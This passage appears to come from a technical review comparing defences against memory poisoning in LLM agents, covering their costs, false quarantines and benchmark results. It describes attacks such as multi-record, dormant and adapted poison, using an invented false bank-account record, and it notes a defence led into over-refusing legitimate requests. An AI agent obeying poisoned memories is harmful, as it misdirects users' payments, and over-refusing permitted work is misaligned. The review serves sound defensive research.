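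They also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, the detector's estimates approach the average labels of the pairs they kept. The proof doesn't cover the pairs they discarded.

One of DriftGuard's own tests suggests that rewriting often damages useful memories. Task completion collapsed on all three benchmarks when the threshold was set so low that DriftGuard rewrote almost everything. Clean rewrites would have left harmless memories about as useful as before. If the check on training pairs missed some of this damage, a harmless memory could be labelled "yes" for "action changed", because that label covers changes for the worse as well as for the better.

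A more basic problem is that the rewrite may not remove a false fact. The false Harrow record contains only a supplier's name and an account number. The rewriting model receives the memory without the current task and is instructed to remove harmful directions and preserve harmless facts, so it would probably leave the account number alone. The agent would then pay the false account in both runs, and Pan and colleagues would either label the memory harmless or discard the pair. Even if the finished detector flagged the record, the rewrite could leave the false number in place. MemAudit avoids this problem by removing the whole record.

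Changing one memory at a time also misses redundant and combined causes, as it does in MemAudit. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't capture such interactions.

DriftGuard can still succeed when several memories carry the same poison. In one example, three of the four retrieved memories contained the same hidden rule, and the detector gave them risk scores of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.20. These scores are not high, but all are far above the threshold of 0.033 for that benchmark. The low threshold may partly make up for labels that understate the risk of duplicated poison, but it also makes DriftGuard more likely to rewrite harmless memories.

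*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) includes an optional check that reruns the agent without memory and attributes unsafe behaviour to memory only if the agent then behaves safely. Adding this check to the training replays would reveal cases in which memory caused the harm but no single rewrite prevented it. Finding the memories responsible would still require testing them in groups.

### Measuring influence at the moment of action

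Some influence can be measured live if the agent doesn't have to finish the task. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this for prompt injection. When an agent proposes a sensitive action $Y$, such as sending money, the software removes one part $X$ of the context $C$ and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

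A smaller model calculates these probabilities for all the parts in one batch. Suppose removing a web page lowers the probability of a payment from 0.8 to 0.01, while removing the user's request lowers it only to 0.4. The page's influence is $\ln 80 = 4.4$ and the request's is $\ln 2 = 0.7$. CausalArmor would clean the page and have the agent choose again, because outside text influenced the payment more than the user's request did.

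In a test with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 89% to 4%. Task completion without attacks fell from 74% to 71%, and tasks took 38% longer.

Kim and colleagues tested it on tool outputs, so its performance on stored memories is unknown. An honest memory could also have more influence than the user's request. If an employee asks the assistant to pay Harrow's invoice and only a stored note gives the correct account, removing that note would make the correct payment very unlikely. DriftGuard's labels are better suited to this case because they also record whether the outcome was harmful.

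### Weakening suspect memories with DREAM

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DREAM, a defence that makes suspect memories harder to retrieve. DREAM tests each memory's embedding without running the agent, so it doesn't measure the memory's effect on behaviour.

Each memory has a weight between 0 and 1, and the search multiplies the memory's similarity to the request by this weight. Between tasks, DREAM adds random noise to every embedding $v$ to get a shifted version $\tilde{v}$, then calculates

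$$R = \cos(\tilde{v}, v) + p + e^{2(\cos(\tilde{v}, v) - 1)}$$

The first term measures how far the noise moved the embedding. The second, $p$, is higher when the shifted embedding is closer to its original position than to the average of all memories. The third is calculated entirely from the first and ranks memories in the same order, so it can't separate poisoned memories from honest ones any better than the first does. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a measure of coherence in meaning and report that it separates them more clearly.

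DREAM treats a memory as suspect if $R$ is more than 0.8 standard deviations below average. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be about 21% of memories in each round, however few were poisoned. The weight of a suspect memory then shrinks:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0(1 + ks)(1 - c)$$

Here $s$ is the level of suspicion and $c$ is a record of past usefulness. In the hospital-records tests, $\lambda_0$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 10. With these settings, a fully suspect memory with no record of usefulness would keep 1.2% of its weight after one round. As published, the rule also weakens memories that pass the check but have a usefulness score of 0.5 or less. A legitimate, unused note, with $c = 0$, would keep 67% of its weight after one round and 2% after ten.

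The claim that DREAM reduces attack success by over 95% refers to the AgentPoison attack on the eICU hospital records. The attack success rate there fell from 100% to 2.1% with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 62.5% to 3.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5, a 94% reduction. On a second set of hospital records, it fell to zero with both models. DREAM also worked well against the MINJA attack on hospital records, but against a question-answering agent using GPT-5.4-mini, MINJA still succeeded in 12% of attempts, down from 91%.

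These results depend heavily on DREAM's settings. The main results match those from the most accurate settings in Liu and colleagues' sensitivity tests, and Liu and colleagues don't mention choosing those settings on separate data. On the eICU records, the ASR was 2% with $\lambda_0$ at 0.6, about 99% at 0.7 and 0.8, and below 1% at 0.9. A stronger decay should weaken poisoned memories more, so this pattern suggests that something else, perhaps chance, determines whether the defence works. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the noise test could design memories to pass it, but they did not test such an attack.

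## What does each defence cost when nobody is attacking?

A defence has to check everything an agent stores and retrieves, although most of it is harmless in ordinary use. The firm running the agent therefore pays for the defence even if no attack ever comes. The attack success rate (ASR) does not measure this cost.

A full account of a defence's overhead covers computation, delay, harmless memories lost, human review of alarms, and the logging or redesign the defence requires. The table uses an invented month at the firm that buys from Harrow Paper. The firm's assistant receives 3,000 messages (turns) and handles 1,000 requests, retrieving ten memories for each.

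| Cost | What it grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Number of checks, and tokens per check | 10,000 checks of 100 tokens use 1 million tokens |
| Delay | Checks that must finish before the agent can continue | Ten checks of 1.2 seconds, one after another, add 12 seconds to a request |
| Harmless memories lost | Number of checks, and the share that wrongly block something | At 2%, 10,000 checks withhold a harmless memory 200 times |
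| Human review | Number of alarms, and minutes per alarm | 100 alarms of 6 minutes take 10 hours |
| Logging and redesign | Amount of data kept, and how much of the software must change | Logging 10,000 retrieved memories of 1 kilobyte takes 10 megabytes, plus the work of building the log |

### How many checks a defence makes

The amount of computation depends first on where the defence acts. With $T$ turns, $Q$ requests and $k$ memories retrieved for each request,

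$$\text{write checks} = T, \qquad \text{read checks} = Q \times k$$

The firm's assistant would need 3,000 write checks or 10,000 read checks a month. If it took in the same 3,000 turns but handled only 100 requests, read checks would drop to 1,000, a third of the number of write checks.

An attribution tool such as MemAudit runs only after harm. If there are $E$ harmful events and the agent retrieved $m$ memories in each, removing one memory at a time takes

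$$\text{replays} = E \times m$$

Twenty harmful events with five memories each require 100 replays, one for each memory. Running each replay three times to allow for chance brings the total to 300, and testing every pair of memories would add another 200 before any repeats. Each replay runs a whole task, which can take far more computation than a short yes-or-no check. In a month with no harmful events, the firm runs no replays and pays only for keeping the logs and the test environment.

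### Time, staff and records

Gowda measured the 1.2 seconds in the table by timing GPT-4o-mini as it judged one record. If the software sends all ten checks at once, the wait is roughly as long as the slowest check. Checks on memory writes can often run after a session ends, when nobody is waiting, but a new memory is then unavailable until its check finishes. DriftGuard, which uses a small model to choose which memories to rewrite, added 1.5 seconds per task.

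Staff time spent reviewing alarms can easily exceed all the other costs. Even at its best, Leong's session rule would raise about 2,445 false alarms in 10,000 sessions, and at six minutes each, staff would need about 245 hours to review them. A firm can avoid this review by letting the software drop whatever it flags, but then it loses the legitimate memories that were flagged by mistake.

When a control requires a person to approve risky actions, the workload depends on how many there are. Suppose the assistant makes 300 payments a month and a tenth of them lack the two independent sources that TMA-NM requires. At six minutes each, staff would spend three hours a month approving those 30 payments.

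Storage for a log is usually cheap (the example in the table takes 10 megabytes). Changing the software to add a provenance control is harder, because every record needs a trustworthy origin label, including records the assistant stored before the labels existed. A log of retrieved memories also creates a second copy of any customer data in them, which the firm must protect and eventually delete.

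### Four defences on harmless conversations

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured two of these costs, computation and lost memories, with no attack present. The tests used the first 150 turns of five conversations from LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations with questions about them, and 255 questions whose supporting evidence fell within those turns.

The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It read each conversation turn by turn, stored memories and then retrieved ten for each question. One run through all five conversations therefore had 750 turns and 2,550 retrieved memories. Bhowmik tested four defences:

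- **Pattern rules** block a turn that matches any of eight typical injection phrasings.
- **A provenance check** blocks a turn that didn't come from the user.
- **Anomaly detection** has the language model label each turn as suspicious or benign.
- **A read-time filter** has the model decide whether to trust or drop each retrieved memory. The model sees neither the question nor the turn that the memory came from.

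Bhowmik tested each defence alone and then all four together, with three runs of each setup and three more with no defence. A question counted as correct if the assistant got it right in at least two of the three runs. Bhowmik then compared each setup with the undefended assistant question by question. Without this pairing, differences in difficulty between conversations could easily hide an effect of a few points. In an earlier version of the study, the undefended assistant's accuracy ranged from 50.5% on one conversation to 81.3% on another.

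| Defence | Model calls per run | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 750 | 1.5% |
| Read-time filter | 2,550 | 3.0% |
| All four | about 3,300 | 4.5% |

The filter made 3.4 times as many calls as the anomaly detector but used only twice as many tokens, probably because a stored memory is shorter than a full turn. The filter's verdict on a memory doesn't depend on the question, so the software could have used fewer tokens by saving each verdict and reusing it whenever the same memory was retrieved again. The undefended assistant stored about 1,300 memories per run in the earlier version, so reusing verdicts would have cut the number of calls by about half or more.

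The percentages are low partly because the assistant itself used so many tokens. In the earlier version, the undefended assistant used 24.6 million tokens over three runs, or about 11,000 per turn, including those used to answer questions. If another assistant used a tenth as many, the same anomaly detector would add about 15% instead of 1.5%, even though the detector itself used no more tokens.

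### Memories dropped for no good reason

Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy from any defence, with intervals of ±2.4 to ±4.6 points around the estimates. The filter nevertheless dropped harmless memories. The measure for this is the false quarantine rate, the share of a defence's decisions on harmless traffic that block or drop something:

$$\text{false quarantine rate} = \frac{\text{items blocked or dropped}}{\text{decisions made}}$$

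For the read-time filter the rate was 2.2%, or about 56 of the 2,550 memories it judged in each run. Those drops affected 14.9% of the questions, because each question had ten chances to lose a memory. If every memory had the same independent chance of being dropped, the share of questions affected would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{10} = 20\%$$

The real figure was lower because several dropped memories sometimes belonged to the same question. An audit of 50 dropped memories found that 48 had been removed without justification.

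The assistant could often answer correctly anyway, because some of the ten memories have nothing to do with the question and a fact may appear in several of them. But if the filter dropped the only memory of Harrow's delivery days, the assistant would have to ask or guess.

The test could also have missed a real loss of accuracy. If the filter actually lowered accuracy by three points, the answers to about one in five of the questions it affected would have gone from right to wrong, but with intervals this wide the result could still look like no effect. A firm deciding whether to use such a filter should therefore check the false quarantine rate and the share of requests affected as well as accuracy.

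### What the test could not measure

The provenance check's zeros are the least informative result, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from. The software treated every turn as the user's own, so the check could never fire. On real traffic, with emails, web pages and documents from outside, it would block many turns, including useful ones. Karunanidhi's test on Aegis showed how much useful content can be blocked when the true answers come from untrusted channels.

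The provenance runs indicate how much accuracy varies by chance. Neither the provenance check nor the pattern rules blocked anything, but accuracy on a single conversation still differed from the undefended assistant's by up to 9 points. The model gave different results on identical runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible.

The test of all four defences together doesn't show how losses add up, because the other three added almost nothing to the filter's own drops. In Bhowmik's runs, two of the write-time checks blocked nothing, and the anomaly detector blocked turns only in some conversations. If two controls wrongly blocked 2% and 3% of harmless records, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%.

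Five conversations are also a small sample. One of Bhowmik's statistical tests treats each conversation as one observation and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Five conversations allow only 32 patterns of gains and losses, so even if accuracy fell in all five, the test could not give a probability below 2/32, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

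Every conversation used the same small model, and other models may be more or less likely to treat a short memory without context as suspicious. Bhowmik didn't report delay, because the model provider slowed some requests when the tests sent too many, which would have made the times misleading. The test also didn't measure staff time or the cost of logging.

### A loss caused by the wrong model

The earlier version of the study reported that the read-time filter did reduce accuracy, by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.05 to 9.0). It supported this borderline result by noting that accuracy fell in all three runs with the filter alone and in all three with the four defences together.

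Bhowmik later discovered that GPT-4o-mini had answered the questions in all six of those runs, while Gemini had answered them for the undefended assistant. GPT-4o-mini had also decided which memories to drop. The swap alone had caused most of the reported loss. It went unnoticed because none of the calls had failed and the numbers looked plausible.

The results for one of the five conversations show how. These are averages over three runs, for questions that the conversation answers.

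| Model answering | Defence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Read-time filter | 51% |

The filter accounts for at most about 3 points of the 12-point drop between the first and last rows. About 9 points came from changing the model.

Repeating the runs could not expose this mistake, because every repeat contained it. Bhowmik's software now stops any run in which a call reaches the wrong model. Repetition did help identify chance results. In one run, the filter appeared to hurt performance on questions that the assistant should have declined to answer, but the other two runs did not show this effect.

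The false quarantine rate also changed as the study was corrected. An early draft reported 33.6%, which matches the filter's 756 drops divided by the 2,250 turns in three runs. But the filter judges memories, not turns, and it had made 7,650 decisions, so a later draft reported the same drops as 9.9%. The 2.2% rate comes from the corrected runs, in which Gemini made the decisions. A false quarantine rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the number of decisions and the model that made them.

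A firm measuring its own costs could make a similar mistake even if it doesn't change models. Mem0, the memory software in these tests, includes the current date in its instructions to the model. Bhowmik built memory stores from the same 150 turns and compared them in pairs. Stores built on different days agreed on at most 47 turns, while most pairs built on the same day agreed on at least 144. If the firm compared its assistant before and after installing a defence, the change of date could account for some of the difference. Running both versions at the same time avoids this.

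### When one false alarm ends the task

The read-time filter withholds one memory and lets the assistant continue. Many prompt-injection detectors instead screen everything a tool returns, and one alarm can end the whole task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a detector on a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The detector cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it also reduced GPT-4o's success on the tasks from 69.0% to 41.5% when there was no attack. Bhowmik also cites this result.

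That 2024 result was for a detector from the security company ProtectAI. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows that some newer detectors largely avoid blocking tasks when there is no attack. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each AgentDojo task, without a language model or an attack, and gave the tool outputs to fifteen detectors. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The table shows five of the fifteen detectors.

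| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | Tool outputs flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI v2, the detector that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, wrongly flagged about 30% of the outputs but blocked more than two-thirds of the tasks. The tasks had about 3.5 outputs each. If one false alarm blocks a task and false alarms are independent, the share blocked would be 1 − 0.699³·⁵, or about 71%. The share would be higher for tasks with more outputs.

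Liu's figure seems to imply a bigger loss than AgentDojo's. If the detector stopped 69.1% of tasks whether or not GPT-4o could do them, success would fall from 69.0% to about 21%, well below the measured 41.5%. One likely reason is that AgentDojo checks the final state of the accounts and calendars. If the agent has already made a payment when the detector flags the confirmation message, the task may still count as done, whereas Liu counts it as blocked. Liu also used a later release of the benchmark.

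The detectors' results on ordinary prose poorly predicted their results on tool outputs. PIGuard scored a harmless message confirming a password change as almost certainly an attack. Its mistakes came partly from how AgentDojo formats data for the agent. In another of Liu's tests, removing the field names and leaving only the values reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught hardly changed (74.3% to 73.1%). An operator could make that change with little effort.

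These tests screened tool outputs, not stored memories, but blocking an output also affects memory when the memory software builds records from tool outputs. If a detector drops a genuine Harrow invoice, the assistant can neither pay it nor remember it. A firm can estimate this loss in advance, without attack data, by running its own routine tasks through the detector and counting how many it would stop.

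The count may need repeating if the defence updates itself, for example by learning rules from past attacks. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that an attacker can lead such a defence to adopt a rule so broad that the defence refuses legitimate requests. The defence also adopted overly strict rules when there was no attacker, because it mistook sensitive but legitimate work, such as adding an internal colleague, for harm. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. Testing each new rule on harmless requests before the defence adopted it reduced the refusals but did not eliminate them.

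## Can the scores of different defences be compared?

MEMSAD caught 40% of the records planted by the MINJA attack, A-MemGuard cut a similar attack's success rate to 26%, and MemAudit cut MINJA's to zero. These figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. MEMSAD's is a share of poisoned records, while A-MemGuard's is a share of attack trials on a running agent. MemAudit's is also a share of trials, but it was measured after the attack had succeeded and the tool had cleaned the memory store.

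| Kind of defence | Layer | Moment of action | Unit scored | Usual metric | Information needed | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content detector (MEMSAD) | Content | Writing | Record | AUROC, recall, FPR | Text of the record, past requests | A false fact worded like a true one |
| Session monitor (Leong's rule) | Session | During the task | Session | Recall, FPR, precision | Log of tool calls | Memory inserted without a logged call |
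| Predictor of causal effect (DriftGuard) | Causal | Before each action | Memory at one step | AUPRC, AUROC, ASR | Replays for training, steps so far | Harm with several sufficient causes |
| Comparison of records (A-MemGuard) | Content | Retrieval | Attack trial | ASR | Several records on the same matter | Forged records in the majority |
| Write policy (prompt hardening) | Content | Writing | Attack trial | Injection rate | Conversation and outside text | Attacks adapted to the policy |
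| Provenance control (TMA-NM) | Storage | Writing and tool call | Attack trial | ASR, tasks completed | Reliable origin labels | False records from trusted sources |
| Attribution tool (MemAudit) | Causal and storage | After harm | Attack trial | ASR after deletion | Retrieved records, store, replay environment | Duplicate poison, unnoticed harm |

### One attack at 77%, 11% and zero

Even success rates for attacks with the same name may not be comparable. Dong and colleagues reported that MINJA changed the agent's reasoning in 76.8% of attempts. Gowda added ten MINJA records to a store of 1,000, and the search returned at least one of them for only 14% of the targeted requests. Multiplying that 14% by the original paper's 76% gave an estimated success rate of 11%. But when Gowda tested GPT-4o-mini on the retrieved records, it acted on none of them, which would make the rate zero.

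Sunil and colleagues describe the conditions in the original MINJA tests as largely idealised. Results also depend on what the store contains. When Gowda used a store with many passages on similar subjects, the share of requests that retrieved a MINJA record rose from 14% to 58%.

The unit can change the figure just as much. The 14% is a rate per request. If requests were independent, the same attack would give a user who sent 16 of them a 91% chance (1 − 0.86¹⁶) of retrieving poison at least once.

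The search method can also make defences' scores hard to compare. The benchmark *MemPoison* tested GPT-5 with the memory software Mem0 and 500 earlier records. Attacks that needed several poisoned records worked in 8% of cases when the software searched by meaning alone, and in 41% when it also matched exact words. A defence that cut the rate from 41% to 10% would prevent far more attacks than one that cut it from 8% to 4%, even though its final rate would be higher.

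### Counting harms in one invented case

Counting harms puts different defences on one scale. In an invented example, an assistant runs 10,000 sessions over ten weeks. Its memory search returns a poisoned record in 100 of them, and 70% of those 100 sessions end in harm.

| Defence | Calculation | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 0.7 | 70 |
| Detector that quarantines 40% of the poisoned records | 60 × 0.7 | 42 |
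| Blocking control that cuts the ASR to 10% | 100 × 0.1 | 10 |
| Attribution tool that fully repairs the store after the tenth harm | Harms before the repair | 10 |
| The same tool, but nobody notices the harm | No repair | 70 |

The figure of 42 is correct only if the detector is equally likely to catch a record whether or not the attack would have succeeded. If it mainly catches crude attacks that the agent would have ignored, it prevents less harm. In 30 of the 100 sessions, the attack would fail even without the detector. If the detector's 40 catches included all 30 of those, it would prevent only 10 harms and leave 60. If all 40 catches were attacks that would have worked, it would leave 30.

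The 42 is also an average. If all 100 sessions retrieve the same record, the detector either catches it and leaves no harm or misses it and leaves 70. With a 40% chance of catching it, the average is still 42, but no firm would see that number. Repairing the store with an attribution tool is easier in this case, because only one record has to be deleted. If each session retrieves a different poisoned record, the tool must also find records that haven't caused any harm yet.

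The attribution tool's result depends mostly on how soon someone notices. If the harms are spread evenly, there are seven a week.

| Store repaired after | Harms with the attribution tool |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 |
| 3 weeks | 21 |
| 6 weeks | 42 |
| 10 weeks | 70 |

The tool does better than the blocking control only if the repair comes within about ten days, and better than the detector only if it comes within six weeks. Harrow's customer paid the false account on 23 March and heard about it in April, so a delay of several weeks is plausible even when the victim complains.

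A count of harms leaves out false alarms. Suppose the detector has a false positive rate of 2% per record and each search returns five records. The 9,900 clean sessions then involve 49,500 records, and the detector wrongly quarantines 990 of them. If its mistakes are independent, about 950 sessions lose at least one record, or 34 for each of the 28 harms it prevents. If the 2% were instead a rate per session, only 198 sessions would be affected, or seven for each harm prevented.

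### What a fair test would keep the same

A fair comparison would test every defence, and an agent without one, in the same way:

1. The agent uses the same model, memory software and search settings throughout, and starts with a store that already holds several hundred ordinary records.
2. The same attacks arrive through the same channels. In a further round, the attacker gets an equal number of attempts to adapt to each defence.
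3. The agent also handles the same harmless traffic, including true changes, such as a supplier that really has moved banks.
4. The testers set thresholds in advance so that each detector or filter loses the same share of harmless records.
5. They track each poisoned record and its copies from writing to retrieval to action, and use a differential ASR to exclude harm that the agent would have done with a clean memory.
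6. They report tokens, delay and staff time alongside the number of harms. For an attribution tool, they also state how long the harm goes unnoticed.

Tracking the records shows whether the defence deserves the credit for a fall in harm, or whether ordinary records crowded out the poison.

Bhowmik's study is a good model for testing defences on harmless traffic, because it changed only the defence and checked that every call reached the intended model. It also shows that each defence needs its own complete runs, because blocking one turn changes the memories that the software extracts from later ones. For this reason, Bhowmik doesn't count it as a benefit that the assistant's accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the anomaly detector than without a defence. The detector had blocked only 9 of 2,250 turns.

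Existing attack benchmarks each provide part of such a test. MPBench follows an attack into a second session, but Dash and colleagues used it to score prompt-injection filters on incoming text, where coverage was incomplete. MemoryDojo tracks poison over many more sessions, and MemPoison compares more defences.

### Following one poisoned observation for up to 60 sessions

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo by joining office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. They add the attacker's text to a single tool result, and the agent then continues with ordinary work. In 93 of the sequences, all the tasks come from a single area. Another 31 mix the areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed tasks after the agent has taken in a long history of conversations.

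The table shows results for the 93 single-area sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna. In each cell, the first figure is for a basic attack, and the second is for an attack text that another model had repeatedly rewritten to suit that memory system, using separate practice tasks.

| Memory system | Poison written | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks with harm | Sequences with any later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
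| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time but differed greatly in how often it caused harm. Scoring a defence only on whether poison is stored would miss those differences. The systems' ranking also depends on how harm is counted. Under the basic attack, the poison caused harm in more of Letta's later tasks than Graphiti's, but in fewer of Letta's sequences.

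The rewritten attacks caused more harm in every system, in many cases without being retrieved much more often. In Letta, the share of later sessions that retrieved poison rose by only seven percentage points, but the share of those sessions that ended in harm rose from 24% to 64%. A defence tested only against the basic attack could therefore look much stronger than it is.

Letta's results also show how much the contents of the memory store matter. Harm occurred in 46% of later tasks in the single-area sequences and 14% in the mixed ones. When the agent had first taken in about 48 earlier conversations, harm occurred in none of the later tasks, and Letta went from the most affected system to the least affected.

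MemoryDojo also tracks how poison spreads. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the software may record the agent's actions, and that new record can repeat the instruction. Under the basic attack, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison received at least one poisoned record written or altered after the original session. Under the rewritten attacks, 37% to 63% did. Deleting only the original record would leave the later ones in place.

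The real rate of spread could be higher, because Yang and colleagues leave retrieved memories out of the saved transcript to stop the software from copying old records into new ones. An agent that saves its whole context would not have this protection.

Several poisoned records may reinforce one another by making an instruction look like established practice. Obedience could also be the cause of the extra records, since an agent that obeys the poison more often also creates more records of doing so. Testing the same agent with and without the later copies would show whether they make it more likely to obey.

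MemoryDojo measures how well the agent completes its ordinary tasks, but Yang and colleagues have not yet used it to compare defences.

### Twelve defences against the same attacks

*MemPoison* compares defences using 1,227 cases, which it runs on ten language models and three simple kinds of memory store, with and without the poison. In 353 cases one record is openly harmful, in 253 harm requires several records, and in 621 a record stays dormant until a certain kind of request arrives.

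An attacker using several records against Harrow's customer might plant one note that Harrow has opened a second account, another that large invoices go to the newer account, and a third with that account's number. Each note is plausible on its own, and the assistant pays the wrong account only when it reads them together.

The researchers tested twelve defences, including these:

- **Source-weighted search** ranks records from less trusted channels lower.
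- **The consistency check** rejects a new record that conflicts with a trusted one.
- **The novelty filter** rejects records with unfamiliar words, addresses or links.
- **The language-model judge** decides whether a new record is safe and useful to store.

The table shows how often the agent's answer matched the attacker's goal.

| Defence | One harmful record | Several records | Dormant record | All cases |
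|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Source-weighted search | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Consistency check | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Novelty filter | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% |
| The three above combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Language-model judge | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The overall ranking depends on the mix of attacks. Source-weighted search looks weak because half of the cases involve dormant records, but it did better than the consistency check when harm required several records. This is probably because the search returns only three records, so moving one necessary record down the list can be enough to keep the full set from being retrieved.

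The share of attacks a detector stops depends on how many poisoned records each attack needs, as well as on the share of records the detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 40% of poisoned records, each independently of the others. If an attack needs three records, all three escape detection with a probability of 0.6³, or 22%, so the detector would stop 78% of these attacks. If an attack plants three duplicates and needs only one, at least one escapes with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, so the detector would stop only 6%.

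*MemPoison* concludes that defences acting at the write step have a structural blind spot for several-record and dormant attacks. The results support this conclusion better for several-record attacks than for dormant ones. The language-model judge cut the success of dormant attacks by 75%, about as much as the 73% for single harmful records. This is plausible because a dormant record can contain its trigger and instruction in plain text, so a judge can flag them before the trigger arrives.

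Some of the apparent protection against several-record attacks came from the search. On average across the write-step defences, 39% of these attacks got all their records into the store but failed because the search did not return them all. When the researchers let an undefended agent retrieve more records, these attacks succeeded much more often. An operator who increased the number of search results to make an assistant more helpful could lose that protection.

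The researchers also removed the poisoned records from the search results and ran the tasks again. Before the removal, between 37% and 86% of answers matched the attacker's goal, depending on the type of attack. Afterwards, at most 3% did. The program already had information identifying the poisoned records, so the result is an upper limit on what an attribution tool could achieve and does not test whether a tool could find those records.

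In attacks that use several records, removing two of them together lowered the answer's match with the attacker's goal by 0.478 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effects of removing each one separately add up to 0.654. This sum would be 0.478 if the two records contributed independently, and 0.956 if both were always essential. If either record were enough on its own, removing just one would have almost no effect. The sum of 0.654 suggests that many of these attacks depend on both records, so a tool like MemAudit could often detect them.

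The comparison is weaker for harmless memories. For defences with adjustable thresholds, the researchers set the thresholds with the aim of keeping 85% of these memories. The shared target makes those defences easier to compare, but losing the other 15% would mean 450 lost memories a month in a system that stores 3,000 harmless ones.

Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 93% to 94% for all but one of the defences, but these tests would not reveal many of the losses of accuracy that a defence could cause. The runs without an attack contain only background records, which the consistency check and novelty filter admit without screening. They include no true updates, such as a real change of bank, which the consistency check might reject.

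A separate test shows how large this hidden loss can be. A control that rejected every update cut the attack's success rate to 3.7%, lower than any of the twelve defences in the main test, but the agent correctly answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a true update. The main results don't include this accuracy figure for the other defences, or the tokens and time that each one adds.

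The scoring program may also make the attacks look somewhat more successful than they were. In a check against two human readers, it labelled as poisoned 193 answers that both readers agreed were poisoned and 63 that both considered ambiguous.

### When two defences miss the same attack

The benefit of combining two defences depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose 80 of 100 attacks contain suspicious wording and the other 20 are plain false facts. If two content detectors each miss 5% of the suspicious texts and 80% of the false facts, each misses 4 + 16 = 20 attacks.

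If their misses were independent, both would miss an attack with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and four attacks would get through. But both find the false facts difficult. Even if their mistakes are independent within each type of attack, the expected number that get through is

$$80 \times 0.05^2 + 20 \times 0.8^2 = 13$$

If the second detector missed exactly the same attacks as the first, all 20 would get through and it would add nothing.

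Now replace the second detector with a provenance check that misses 20% of attacks regardless of their wording. The expected number is then

$$80 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 4$$

The provenance check has the same overall miss rate as the second detector, but it adds more protection because its misses don't depend on wording.

The results for the combined defence in *MemPoison* allow a rough test of whether different defences miss attacks independently. With no defence, several-record attacks succeeded 52% of the time. Source-weighted search alone left 33% of that rate, the consistency check left 44%, and the novelty filter left 39%. If their misses were independent, the three together would leave about 5.7% of it, a success rate of 2.9%. The measured rate was 11.6%, four times as high.

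| Attack | Expected if misses were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Several records | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Dormant record | 18.3% | 14.2% |

The control that rejected every update still scored 3.7%, which suggests that some answers match the attacker's goal even when no poison is stored. Allowing for this raises the expected rate for several-record attacks to about 5.5%, still less than half the measured rate. The three defences therefore seem to miss many of the same several-record attacks. For single records, their misses look close to independent, and for dormant records the combination did slightly better than independence would predict. Comparing the cases that each defence missed would test this directly.

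Defences that rely on the same information often miss the same attacks. Leong argues that other monitors that read only tool calls, such as VIGIL and TraceAegis, also miss silently inserted memories, so adding a second such monitor would not solve the problem.

Gowda's tests include a small example of adding a different kind of information. MEMSAD+, a version of MEMSAD, looks at sequences of letters as well as embeddings. Unlike embeddings, letter sequences change noticeably when an attacker swaps in synonyms. On the original InjecMEM records, MEMSAD caught 20% and MEMSAD+ caught 60%. After synonym replacement, MEMSAD caught none and MEMSAD+ caught 40%.

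Extra layers also use more tokens, as Bhowmik's test of four defences together showed. An attacker who knows the layers can also look for an attack that passes all of them. For example, a dishonest clerk with a valid login could get past both a content detector and a provenance check, so that only an attribution tool would be left to trace the payment afterwards.
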